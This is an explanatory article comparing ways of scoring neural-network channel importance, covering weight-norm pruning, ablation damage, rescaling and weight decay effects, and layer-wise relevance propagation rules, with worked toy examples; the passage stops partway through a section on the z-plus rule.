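# Judging which channels of a trained network matter: relevance scores compared with weight size

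## What does it mean for a channel to matter?

A neural network is a stack of layers that each turn one set of numbers into another, and a channel is one of the features a layer outputs. Image classifiers have thousands of channels, and large language models have hundreds of thousands. Engineers who want a smaller or faster network need to know which channels they can delete, and researchers need to know which ones a prediction depends on in order to explain it. Both rank the channels by an importance score, a number representing how much each one matters.

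The score that takes the least computation is the size of a channel's weights, the numbers learned in training that the layer multiplies its inputs by. Other scores require running the network on data. Relevance scores, for instance, divide the network's output among the channels, working layer by layer back towards the input. Two scores can rank the same channels very differently, partly because "importance" covers several properties.

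### From incoming weights to the output

In a convolutional network, the standard design for images over much of the 2010s, each layer takes in a stack of grids. For the first layer, these are the red, green and blue planes of the picture. The layer has a set of filters, each a small block of weights, often 3 by 3 for every incoming grid. It slides each filter across the grids, multiplies the weights by the values underneath, adds up the products and adds a constant (the bias). It then applies a simple nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is a new grid, called a feature map. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016) describes each filter as generating one feature map, so counting filters, feature maps or channels gives the same number. VGG-16, an image classifier used in many pruning experiments, has 4,224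 of them in its convolutional layers.

Transformers, the networks behind language models, hold one vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each block of the network computes something from these vectors and adds the result back, which is why researchers call the running total the residual stream. Some blocks are attention blocks, which move information between tokens. The others are dense, or feed-forward, blocks, and these contain the channels. Leaving out biases and normalisation, a dense block computes

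$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x),$$

where $x$ is the token's vector, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are weight matrices and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, split this formula into single channels, which they call neurons. Channel $k$ has a row $w_k$ of $W_1$, its incoming weights. The product of that row with $x$, passed through $\sigma$, is one number, the activation $a_k$. The channel also has a column $v_k$ of $W_2$, its outgoing weights, and the block adds $a_k v_k$ to the stream. Many recent models compute the activation from two rows and multiply the results, but the channel still yields one number and still has one outgoing column. The five models of two to four billion parameters that Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, study have between 229,376 and 350,208 such channels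 each.

The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible answer, and a last step converts the logits into probabilities. A language model computes the logit of a candidate next token $c$ by taking the dot product of the final vector and a vector $u_c$ that belongs to that token. Since the final vector is a sum, the part of the logit that comes directly from channel $k$ is $a_k\,(v_k \cdot u_c)$. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls this direct logit attribution. If the activation $a_k$ is 2 and $v_k \cdot u_c$ is 0.5, the channel adds 1 to the logit. On a text where the activation is 0, it adds nothing.

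The channel also affects the logit indirectly, because later blocks take $a_k v_k$ as part of their input, and what they compute from it can strengthen, cancel or reverse the direct effect. In a plain convolutional network, nearly every channel affects the logit only indirectly. Its outgoing weights are the parts of the next layer's filters that apply to its feature map, and the logit is computed many layers later.

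### Size, contribution and loss on removal

Calling a channel important can mean that its weights are large. The usual measure is the weight norm, which can be computed without data. It is either the sum of the absolute values of the incoming weights (L1) or the square root of the sum of their squares (L2).

A channel can also matter because it contributes a lot to a given output. This contribution depends on the input, so the same channel may supply much of the logit for one picture and none of it for another. Direct logit attribution measures only the channel's direct contribution to the logit, while relevance scores try to include its indirect contribution through later layers too.

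A channel can also matter in the sense that the network does worse without it. In *Skeletonization*, a 1988 conference paper, Mozer and Smolensky took the real question about a unit to be how well the network does with it and how well it does without it.

A small invented network shows how far these can come apart. Suppose channels A and B both output 1 whenever a picture contains a wheel, and the later layers compute

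$$y = \max(0, A+B) - \max(0, A+B-1).$$

For a picture with a wheel, $y = 2 - 1 = 1$. Any method that divides this output between the channels and treats A and B alike gives each half. But deleting A leaves the output unchanged, at $1 - 0 = 1$. Suppose there is also a channel C, with weights ten times as large, tuned to a pattern that no picture in the data contains. C has the highest weight norm of the three, but it contributes nothing, and removing it doesn't change the output for any picture in the data.

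*Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (Safaai, Landau and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates how strongly a channel is related to the task from whether the other channels in its layer could take over its function once it is removed, a distinction that a single score blurs.

### Measuring the damage

Removal damage puts the "without it" question into a formula. Take $n$ samples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, let $f(x)$ be the output of interest, and compare the intact network with one in which channel $k$ is stuck at zero:

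$$D_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[f(x_i) - f(x_i;\ a_k = 0)\Big].$$

The channel is zero at every position of a feature map or every token of a text. All other weights keep their values, and the later layers recompute their outputs from the altered input. If $f$ is the logit of the correct class, a positive $D_k$ means the channel was helping the network classify the input correctly.

The choice of $f$ can affect how much a channel appears to matter. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so if removing a channel lowers all the logits equally, any single logit falls but the prediction stays the same. Many researchers therefore use the difference between two logits, accuracy, or the loss (the error measure that training minimises). With the loss, the subtraction is reversed because a higher loss is worse. Accuracy is a coarse measure of a single channel's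 effect because it changes only when an answer becomes right or wrong.

Removing a channel can lower the loss as well as raise it, so a channel that helps on half of the samples and hurts equally on the other half has an average damage of zero. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, define two versions of the measurement, one that keeps the sign of the change in loss over the dataset and one that takes its absolute value. A channel whose removal greatly lowers the loss is the best candidate for deletion under the signed version but ranks as important under the absolute version.

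A common alternative to setting a channel to zero is to replace it with its mean activation over the samples. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018), a paper on removing neurons in a ranked order, notes that holding a channel at any constant amounts to deleting it and adjusting the biases of the next layer. Using zero leaves those biases unchanged, while using the mean adds the channel's average contribution to each of them.

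Replacing a channel with zero and replacing it with its mean can give very different answers. Suppose a channel outputs close to 5 on every input and feeds the logit through a weight of 0.4. Setting it to zero lowers the logit by about 2 each time. Setting it to its mean changes almost nothing, because the channel is nearly constant and a bias could replace it. Mean replacement measures only the effect of the channel's variation, while zero replacement also includes the effect of its average level. Where the logit depends linearly on the channel, the signed changes under mean replacement average to exactly zero over the samples, because the activation's deviations above and below its mean cancel. Mean replacement therefore requires averaging the absolute changes or measuring the loss instead.

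Replacing an activation deletes the information it carried, which is the effect one wants to measure. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) warn that any replacement value may also give later layers false information, or a combination of values that never occurred in training. The output then suffers for a reason that has little to do with the lost information. They call this effect spoofing, and their remedy is to search for the constant that does the least harm. For pruning, zero with unchanged biases remains the natural choice, because it reproduces what happens when an engineer deletes the channel and changes nothing else.

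### Why a score is needed at all

The simplest plan for an engineer who cares about removal damage is to measure it for every channel and delete the channels that cause the least. Testing one channel at a time is feasible in small networks. It takes one run through the samples per channel, so VGG-16 needs 4,224 runs. A language model with 229,376 channels, tested on a thousand prompts, needs more than 229 million forward passes.

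But engineers want to delete many channels together, and the total damage cannot be found by adding up the damage from deleting each channel alone. In the invented network above, removing either A or B alone does no damage, but removing both loses the whole output. Someone who chose channels by their individual damage would delete both. To be certain of finding the best selection, one would have to test every subset of channels, and VGG-16 has $2^{4224}$ subsets, a number with 1,272 digits. Restricting the search hardly helps, because there are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ ways to choose half the channels in a single 64-channel layer.

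A greedy procedure avoids testing every subset of channels. It deletes the channel whose removal does the least damage, measures all the remaining ones again, and repeats. Halving VGG-16's convolutional channels this way would still take about 6.7 million runs through the samples, and Molchanov and colleagues judge that even this kind of exact measurement takes too much computation to use in practice. They call it the oracle and look for scores that approximate it with less computation. Weight norms, activations, gradients and relevance scores can all serve this purpose.

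### Pruning, and what it tests

The main use of importance scores is pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained network. Unstructured pruning replaces individual weights with scattered zeros. The weight matrices keep their shape, and ordinary hardware multiplies the zeros like any other number, so a speed-up typically depends on special software. Channel scores are used for structured pruning, which deletes whole units, such as channels or attention heads, and leaves smaller matrices that run faster on standard machines.

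Deleting a channel removes weights on both sides of it. In a convolutional network, this means removing a filter, its feature map, and the parts of the next layer's filters that applied to that map. Li and colleagues calculate that removing $m$ of a layer's $n$ filters saves a fraction $m/n$ of the computation in that layer and in the next. In a transformer's dense block, deleting a channel removes both the row $w_k$ and the column $v_k$. Some channels are harder to remove because other parts of the network depend on them. Residual image networks add each block's output to its input, so the channels at the end of a block have to match those at the start, and an engineer can prune freely only inside the block.

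After pruning a network, most engineers fine-tune it, training the remaining weights further so that the network recovers. The standard method, given as an algorithm in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (2020), is to train a network to convergence and then alternate between pruning and fine-tuning. Others skip the fine-tuning. Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019), who prune by relevance scores in *Pruning by Explaining*, treat this as a separate scenario, for cases where data or computing power is too scarce. Skipping fine-tuning is common with large language models, and Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *From Local to Global*, do so because retraining after every pruning step takes too many resources.

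Pruning is also the main test of the scores. An experimenter ranks the channels by two scores, deletes the same share from the bottom of each ranking (the pruning rate) and compares the remaining accuracy. Deleting from the top is a useful check, since it should quickly ruin the network if the ranking is good. Scores are better compared without fine-tuning, because further training lets the remaining channels take over lost work, and two rankings of unequal quality may then reach much the same accuracy. The experiment also needs a comparison with random deletion, because a network with plenty of spare channels will keep most of its accuracy under almost any ranking at a low pruning rate. Even without fine-tuning, pruning tests only how much accuracy is lost when channels are removed. If channel A contributes half the output, a score that credits it with half is correct regardless of how deleting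 A affects accuracy.

Every score except the weight norm also needs input data. Yeom and colleagues call these inputs reference samples, while papers on language models usually call them a calibration set. According to *Think Before You Prune* (2025), the standard choices are general text collections such as C4 and WikiText. The ranking depends on those samples. For example, a channel that responds only to French will have an activation near zero on English text, so a score built from activations will rank it near the bottom, even if the channel is important for French. *GPrune-LLM* (Liu, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a pruning decision depends on the distribution the calibration set came from, whether or not it resembles the text the model will process in use.

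### The other use: interpretation

Mozer and Smolensky wanted their measure for understanding networks as much as for trimming them. They hoped that a network stripped to its most important units would be simple enough to describe by a few rules. Current work with a similar aim looks for circuits, small sets of components that cause a particular behaviour, such as adding numbers or picking the right name to finish a sentence. The reference samples for finding a circuit are examples of that one task. To check a candidate circuit, Li and Subramani set all its components to zero at once and measure the drop in accuracy. Removing any large set does some harm, so they compare this drop with the drop from removing a random set of the same size and mix of component types.

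An engineer and someone interpreting a network can reasonably want different things from a score. For the engineer, channel A in the invented network is unnecessary as long as B is there. An interpreter asking how the network recognises wheels would get a wrong answer from a method that left A out, and a worse one from a method that tested A and B one at a time and dismissed both.

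## Why can the size of a channel's weights mislead?

The best-known rule for pruning channels by weight size comes from Li and colleagues. They score filter $j$ of a convolutional layer by its L1 norm,

$$s_j = \sum_{l}\sum_{p} |w_{j,l,p}|,$$

where $l$ runs over the grids that enter the layer and $p$ over the positions in the filter's block of weights for each grid. They sort the filters of the layer by this score and delete the lowest $m$. They also tried the L2 norm on VGG-16, and apart from a slight advantage for L1 in one layer, they found no significant difference.

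Li and colleagues score filters by the size of their weights. They assume that filters with small weights tend to produce feature maps with weak activations, because all filters in a layer receive the same inputs. The rule also depends on weak feature maps mattering little to the output, which they take for granted.

### Four units and one input

A small layer shows how both assumptions can fail. Four ReLU units without biases receive two inputs, and the output is the sum of their activations, each multiplied by the unit's outgoing weight. For the input (1, 2), unit A computes $3 \cdot 1 - 2 \cdot 2 = -1$, which the ReLU turns into 0, while unit B computes $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.5 \cdot 2 = 1.5$. The four units' weighted activations add up to $0 + 6 + 3 - 2 = 7$.

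| Unit | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | L1 norm | Activation | Contribution | Output without the unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −2) | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 | 1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | (2, 1) | −0.5 | 3 | 4 | −2 | 9 |

Pruning by L1 norm removes B first, and the output falls from 7 to 1. Removing A, which has the highest norm, does not change the output on this input. The L2 norm ranks the units in the same order.

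For B, C and D, a larger norm does go with a larger activation, as Li and colleagues assume. The ranking still gets B wrong, because its outgoing weight of 4 turns the weakest of the three activations into the largest contribution. With A, the trouble is the direction of the incoming weights. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, write the sum that a unit computes from its inputs as

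$$w \cdot x = \|w\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the weights and the input. The L2 norm is only one of the three factors. For the input (1, 2), $\cos\theta$ is 0.95 for B and −0.12 for A, and when the cosine is negative, a ReLU unit without a bias outputs zero however large its weights are.

A does matter for some inputs, though. On the input (2, 1), its activation is 4 and the output is 10.5. Deleting A lowers the output by 4, more than deleting C would. A's norm is 5 in both cases. Measuring how much A matters overall would take a set of reference samples.

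The inputs to a layer can also differ greatly in size. A weight of 0.1 on an input that is usually around 100 adds ten times as much as a weight of 1 on an input that is usually around 1. The same problem occurs in regression, where changing a predictor from metres to millimetres divides its coefficient by a thousand. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* that selecting predictors by coefficient size requires normalising them first, and that neural networks often don't meet this condition.

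In large language models, a few inputs to a layer are far larger than the rest. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) attributes the poor performance of weight size as a guide in these models to such outliers. The pruning method Wanda corrects for them by multiplying the size of each weight by the norm of its input. According to *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), Wanda preserves a language model's internal features up to 3.7 times better than pruning by weight size at the same pruning rate. Wanda scores individual weights, but a channel's norm is calculated from the same weights and also ignores the size of their inputs.

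The norm doesn't depend on the task either. Suppose a second output reads the same four units but gives B an outgoing weight of zero. Someone who needs only that output can delete B without affecting the result, yet B's incoming weights, and so its norm, are the same for both outputs. Yeom and colleagues describe a common case, in which a user takes over a network with ten outputs but needs only two. Aketi and Raghunathan (2020) object more generally, in *Gradual Channel Pruning while Training using Feature Relevance Scores*, that L1 and L2 norms depend only on a channel's own weights and so leave out its effect on the final output.

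### The same function with a different ranking

Weight size can mislead even when the weights weren't chosen to make the ranking fail, as they were in the example. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. If B's incoming weights go from (0.5, 0.5) to (5, 5), its activation on (1, 2) rises from 1.5 to 15, and if its outgoing weight drops from 4 to 0.4, its contribution is still 6. B's contribution is also unchanged for every other input, so the network computes the same function. But B's L1 norm rises from 1 to 10, which moves it from last place to first.

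The incoming and outgoing weights of the other units can be rescaled in the same way. With a suitable factor for each unit, rescaling can produce any of the 24 possible rankings by weight size without changing the output on any input. The damage from removing a unit also stays the same. Deleting B, for example, takes away 6 in either version. Since the ranking can change while the function and the damage do not, weight size must partly reflect how the weights happen to be scaled.

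Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, tested how rescaling channels affects pruning by weight size. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the ImageNet dataset. Inside its blocks, they multiplied each channel by 1, 128 or 4,096 at random and divided the matching weights of the next layer by the same number, which left the network's function unchanged. They pruned the smallest individual weights across the whole network, reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training and retrained. With 40% of the weights pruned, accuracy was 63.1% with rescaling and 68.8% without it. With 80% pruned, it was 15.8% with rescaling and 66.5% without it.

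Weight size was compared with a score that rescaling cannot change. The score for a given weight is found by multiplying the absolute weights along each path through the network that uses it, then adding up the products. For a whole unit in the four-unit layer, the score is the L1 norm times the size of the outgoing weight, which gives 5 for A, 4 for B, 2 for C and 1.5 for D. B is no longer last, but A is still first, since this score doesn't use data either.

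### Batch normalisation

In many convolutional networks, the scale of a channel's incoming weights is arbitrary even if its outgoing weights stay fixed, because these networks apply batch normalisation between the filter and the ReLU. During training, batch normalisation takes the values that one filter produces over a batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned number $\gamma$ and adds another, $\beta$.

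Suppose a filter produces the values 1, 2 and 3. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is about 0.82, so the normalised values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A filter with weights ten times as large produces 10, 20 and 30, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 8.2, so its normalised values are the same. Multiplying all of a filter's weights by a positive number therefore has no effect on anything after the normalisation, apart from a slight difference due to the tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

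Ye and colleagues' main objection to pruning by filter norm is that one could, in principle, shrink a filter to almost nothing without changing any prediction, so a small norm does not by itself show that the filter is unimportant. They propose looking at $\gamma$ instead, because it always multiplies a normalised quantity, which they argue makes its size comparable across layers.

But $\gamma$ also has a scale problem. As they note, multiplying $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by some factor and dividing the next layer's weights by the same factor leaves the output unchanged. Their pruning method relies less on comparing sizes. It adds a penalty during training that pushes some of the $\gamma$s to exactly zero, which rescaling cannot change. A channel whose $\gamma$ is zero outputs a constant, which an adjustment to the next layer can replace.

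### Comparing filters from different layers

Norms are even harder to compare across layers, because filters in different layers can have different numbers of weights. A filter in the first layer of VGG-16 has 27 weights, a 3-by-3 block for each of the three colour channels. A filter in one of the last convolutional layers has 4,608 weights, a 3-by-3 block for each of 512 input channels. If the weights were the same size on average, the later filter's L1 norm would be about 170 times as large.

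Li and colleagues therefore compare filters only within a layer. To decide how many filters to delete from each layer, they prune one layer at a time and measure accuracy on validation images. They call the norm a "data-free" criterion, which is true for choosing filters within a layer, but their full procedure needs data.

Even within a layer, the norms may not separate the filters well. *Filter Pruning via Geometric Median for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Acceleration* (2018) reports that the filter norms in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-110 span a range of only about 0.3, compared with 1.7 in the first, so the ranking depends on small differences. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, the smallest norm is about 0.8, so the lowest-ranked filters may be the least important in their layer and still contribute a good deal.

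### What weight decay does for the norm

Maroudis and Xydis (2025), in *Neural expressiveness for beyond importance model compression*, trace doubts about weight size to early researchers who pruned networks using the second derivatives of the loss and warned that small weights can be necessary for a low error. Engineers still use weight size, partly because it is easy to compute. Gonon and colleagues scored all 138 million weights of VGG-16 by size in 1.4 milliseconds, while a score based on second derivatives took between 31 and 675 milliseconds, depending on the number of images. Weight size can also be computed when the training data is private or lost.

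Training gives a better reason than convenience for judging channels by weight size. The rescaling argument shows that a trained network could have badly scaled weights, but the usual way of training makes some scalings more likely than others. Most training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This amounts to adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

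Unit B's incoming weights have an L2 norm of 0.71 and its outgoing weight is 4, so the squares add up to $0.5 + 16 = 16.5$. Multiplying the incoming weights by about 2.4 and dividing the outgoing weight by the same number makes both norms 1.68 without changing the function. The squares then add up to 5.7, and this lowers the penalty. In *PathProx*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that the incoming and outgoing L2 norms of every ReLU unit are equal when the sum of squared weights is as small as the function allows. They call this the Neural Balance Theorem. In a convolutional network, the unit is a channel. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) cites evidence of this balance from both theory and practice.

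In a balanced network, the incoming norm therefore also depends on the outgoing weights. It equals $\sqrt{\|w\|\,\|v\|}$, where $w$ and $v$ are the incoming and outgoing weights before balancing, and rescaling doesn't change the product $\|w\|\,\|v\|$. Yang and colleagues show that this product also limits how much a unit's output can change when its input changes, so a unit without a bias can contribute at most $\|w\|\,\|v\|\,\|x\|$ for an input $x$.

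| Unit | Incoming norm after balancing (L2) | Largest possible contribution for an input as long as (1, 2) | Size of the actual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.90 | 8.06 | 0 |
| B | 1.68 | 6.32 | 6 |
| C | 1.19 | 3.16 | 3 |
| D | 1.06 | 2.50 | 2 |

Balancing moves B from last place to second and puts B, C and D in the right order for this input, but A still comes first. A unit with a small balanced norm contributes little, at least on inputs of ordinary size, while a unit with a large one may or may not contribute much. The balanced norm is therefore better suited to pruning than to interpretation, since an engineer who prunes mainly needs to find channels that are safe to delete.

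Weight decay can also make the norm more reliable for units that are never active. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. If a unit is inactive on every training input, its weights get no gradient from the data and only the decay changes them, so the product of its incoming and outgoing norms shrinks exponentially towards zero. Long training with weight decay would therefore tend to shrink a channel like C in the earlier wheel example, which no picture activates, and the norm would then correctly rank it low. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) shows that weight decay favours solutions in which the weights of many neurons are exactly zero, although Yang and colleagues note that ordinary gradient descent seldom reaches such solutions.

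The ResNet-18 experiment also supports the defence, because the scale that training had produced was evidently usable. Without the artificial rescaling, pruning by weight size did slightly better than pruning by the score that rescaling cannot change, at every pruning rate from 10% to 80%.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, found a weaker link between the size of individual weights and their importance. They set one weight at a time to zero, measured the accuracy, and compared the 10% of weights that mattered most with the largest 10%. The two groups overlapped by about 25% at most, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Single weights barely affect accuracy, so the ranking by effect on accuracy is probably noisy, which would lower the overlap. When they deleted the largest 10% and retrained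 the network, accuracy stayed 10 to 20% below its original level, but nearly all the lasting damage came from deleting a narrow band around the top 0.1%.

### Where the defence stops working

The balance takes time to develop. In the network that Xu and colleagues study, the difference between a unit's squared outgoing and incoming norms shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight decay strength and $t$ is training time. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, halving the difference takes about 35,000 steps of plain gradient descent. Without weight decay, the difference stays at its value at random initialization.

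Batch normalisation is a more serious obstacle, because the theorem relies on a trade between incoming and outgoing weights. If the scale of a filter has no effect on the output, there is nothing to trade. Weight decay keeps shrinking the filter, while the gradient steps, which are then at right angles to the weights, keep lengthening it. Kosson and colleagues calculate the norm at which the two effects cancel, on the simplifying assumption that the steps are mostly noise. For AdamW, a widely used training algorithm, they get

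$$\|w\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{\eta\, C}{2\lambda}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $C$ the number of incoming weights. All filters in a layer have the same $C$, and usually the same $\eta$ and $\lambda$, so all of them should end up with about the same norm. Whatever differences remain would say little about importance.

For stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the older standard for image networks, the predicted norm does depend on the gradients. A filter whose gradients are typically four times as large, after correcting for its scale, ends up with twice the norm. This might help explain why deleting the smallest filters in Li and colleagues' VGG-16 did less harm than deleting random ones in most layers, even though the network had batch normalisation after every convolutional layer, which makes filter scale arbitrary in principle. If they trained it in the way that was standard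 for such networks, the norms would have partly reflected the size of each filter's gradients. Gradient size during training is still only an indirect sign of how much harm deleting a filter would do.

Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which according to Kosson and colleagues makes only whole layers scale-invariant, so the scale of one channel relative to another is still meaningful. With a ReLU, multiplying a channel's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Many transformers instead use a smooth function for which this isn't exactly true, so the balance theorem doesn't cover their channels. In models that multiply two rows together, this rescaling leaves the output unchanged for the row outside the nonlinear function but not for the one inside it.

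In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) pruned the dense blocks of GPT-2, a small language model, by the L2 norm of each channel's incoming weights, without retraining. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The intact model's perplexity was 11.5.

| Share of channels removed | Perplexity, smallest norm first | Perplexity, random |
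|---|---|---|
| 30% | 74.6 | 102 |
| 50% | 262 | 300 |
| 70% | 18,934 | 1,126 |

Deleting channels by norm did somewhat better than random deletion at first and far worse at 70%. But the two methods also differed in scope, because the norm ranking covered the whole model while random deletion took the same share from every layer. Ranking across layers can remove nearly all of a layer whose norms are low, so the poor result at 70% may come from comparing norms between layers rather than from the order within them. Faumi and Sumanathilaka also ran only one random seed, and they describe removing the lowest-norm channels in their method section but later attribute the damage to losing the highest-norm ones. The results are at most weak evidence that the norm identifies dispensable channels in a transformer.

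## How does relevance propagation score a channel?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores a channel using its activation, its outgoing weights and what later layers do with the result, all of which the weight norm leaves out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to find out which pixels an image classifier had relied on. The calculation passes through every layer back to the pixels, so it produces scores for channels as intermediate results.

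The idea behind layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) comes from linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the products. Each product is that input's contribution to the output. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* describes LRP as generalising this to nonlinear networks. LRP treats every unit as a small linear model of the units below it, and links these models together from the output back to the input.

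### The backward pass

LRP begins with a forward pass that stores every unit's activation. The user then picks an output to explain, usually the logit of one class, and its value becomes the total relevance. The backward pass divides this total among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share among the units below it, and so on.

Suppose unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$. In the forward pass it received $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ from unit $i$ below, where $a_i$ is the activation and $w_{ij}$ the weight between them, and these amounts added up to $z_j$. The basic rule passes relevance back in the same proportions:

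$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}.$$

A ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

In the four-unit layer from the previous section, the output for the input (1, 2) starts with a relevance of 7. Unit B contributed 6/7 of the output, so it receives 6, while A, C and D receive 0, 3 and −2. Each unit's relevance also equals the drop in output when that unit is deleted, but only because nothing nonlinear lies between the units and the output.

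One more step leads to the inputs. B computed its sum as 0.5 + 1, so its relevance of 6 splits into 2 for the first input and 4 for the second. C passes back 1 and 2, and D passes back −1 and −1. The first input ends up with 2 and the second with 5, which again add up to 7. This property is called conservation:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)},$$

where $l$ numbers the layers.

Yeom and colleagues see conservation as a practical advantage for pruning, because scores from different layers are shares of the same total and need no rescaling. The L1 norm has no such common scale. But the average share in a layer with 64 channels is eight times as large as in one with 512, because the total is divided among fewer channels. Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, found higher relevance in the first layers of ResNet-50 and attributed it mainly to the small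 number of filters there. Pruning by a single ranking of all channels will therefore tend to remove more channels from wide layers.

Relevance also avoids the scaling problem that affects weight norms. Rescaling B leaves its relevance at 6. It also leaves the split between B's inputs unchanged, because every term in B's sum is multiplied by the same factor.

Conservation alone does not determine the scores, though. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that spreading the output evenly over all pixels or assigning it all to the first pixel would also satisfy conservation. Giving each of the four units 1.75 would conserve the total, just as the basic rule does.

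If a unit adds a constant, called a bias, to its sum, part of its relevance belongs to that constant. Bach and colleagues treat the bias as an extra unit that always outputs 1, so the relevance scores still add up to the output, but the real channels may receive less than all of it. In an extreme case, the wheel network from the first section, $\max(0, A+B) - \max(0, A+B-1)$, they receive none. When A and B are both 1, the basic rule assigns each of them 1 from the first term and −1 from the second, so both end up with zero and the bias of −1 gets the entire output. A different rule assigns half the output to A and half to B.

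### Rules for splitting relevance

The basic rule fails when $z_j$ is zero, because it divides by $z_j$. The epsilon rule adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ with the same sign as $z_j$ (counting zero as positive):

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

Hatefi and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.000001, which makes almost no difference except when the sum is close to zero. A larger value also reduces the relevance that passes through units whose inputs nearly cancel. If a unit receives 5 and −4.99 and has a relevance of 0.01, the basic rule passes back 5 and −4.99, each hundreds of times larger than the unit's own relevance. With $\varepsilon = 1$, it passes back about 0.05 and −0.05. The constant absorbs some relevance, so conservation holds only approximately.

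The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. With $z^+$ for the positive ones and $z^-$ for the negative ones, it is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1,$$

where $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are the sums of the positive and negative contributions. It lets the user decide how much weight to give to evidence for and against the output. A common setting is $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the rule ignores negative contributions altogether and becomes the z-plus rule, which Yeom and colleagues use for pruning:

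$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}\,R_j.$$

The gamma rule lies between the basic rule and z-plus. It gives positive contributions extra weight but keeps the negative ones:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma z_{ij}^+}{z_j + \gamma \sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+}\,R_j.$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the gamma rule is the same as the basic rule, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches z-plus. Its main purpose is to reduce noise. In a deep network, large positive and negative amounts can build up as relevance passes through the layers, and favouring the positive ones makes the result more stable.

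The rules give these scores for the four units on the input (1, 2):

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 6 | 3 | −2 | 7 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 0 | 5.25 | 2.63 | −1.75 | 6.13 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 0 | 9.33 | 4.67 | −7 | 7 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | 0 | 5.68 | 2.84 | −1.51 | 7 |
| Z-plus | 0 | 4.67 | 2.33 | 0 | 7 |

All of them put B first and C second, but they disagree about D. Deleting D raises the output from 7 to 9, yet z-plus gives it the same score as A, which is inactive. The alpha-beta rule gives D a score of −7, although D lowered the output by only 2, because the rule's negative scores always add up to $\beta$ times the total, however weak the negative contributions were.

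Many researchers use different rules in different parts of a network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, for example, applies the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ to the final dense layer and the alpha-beta rule to the convolutional layers. Hatefi and colleagues divide a network into four groups of layers and search for the combination of rules that gives the best pruning results.

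### The reasoning behind z-plus

Ignoring negative contributions may seem arbitrary, but Montavon and colleagues derive the z-plus rule from a more general principle. To explain why a function has the value $f(x)$, they compare $x$ with a reference point $\tilde{x}$ at which the function is zero. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the difference as a sum with one term per input:

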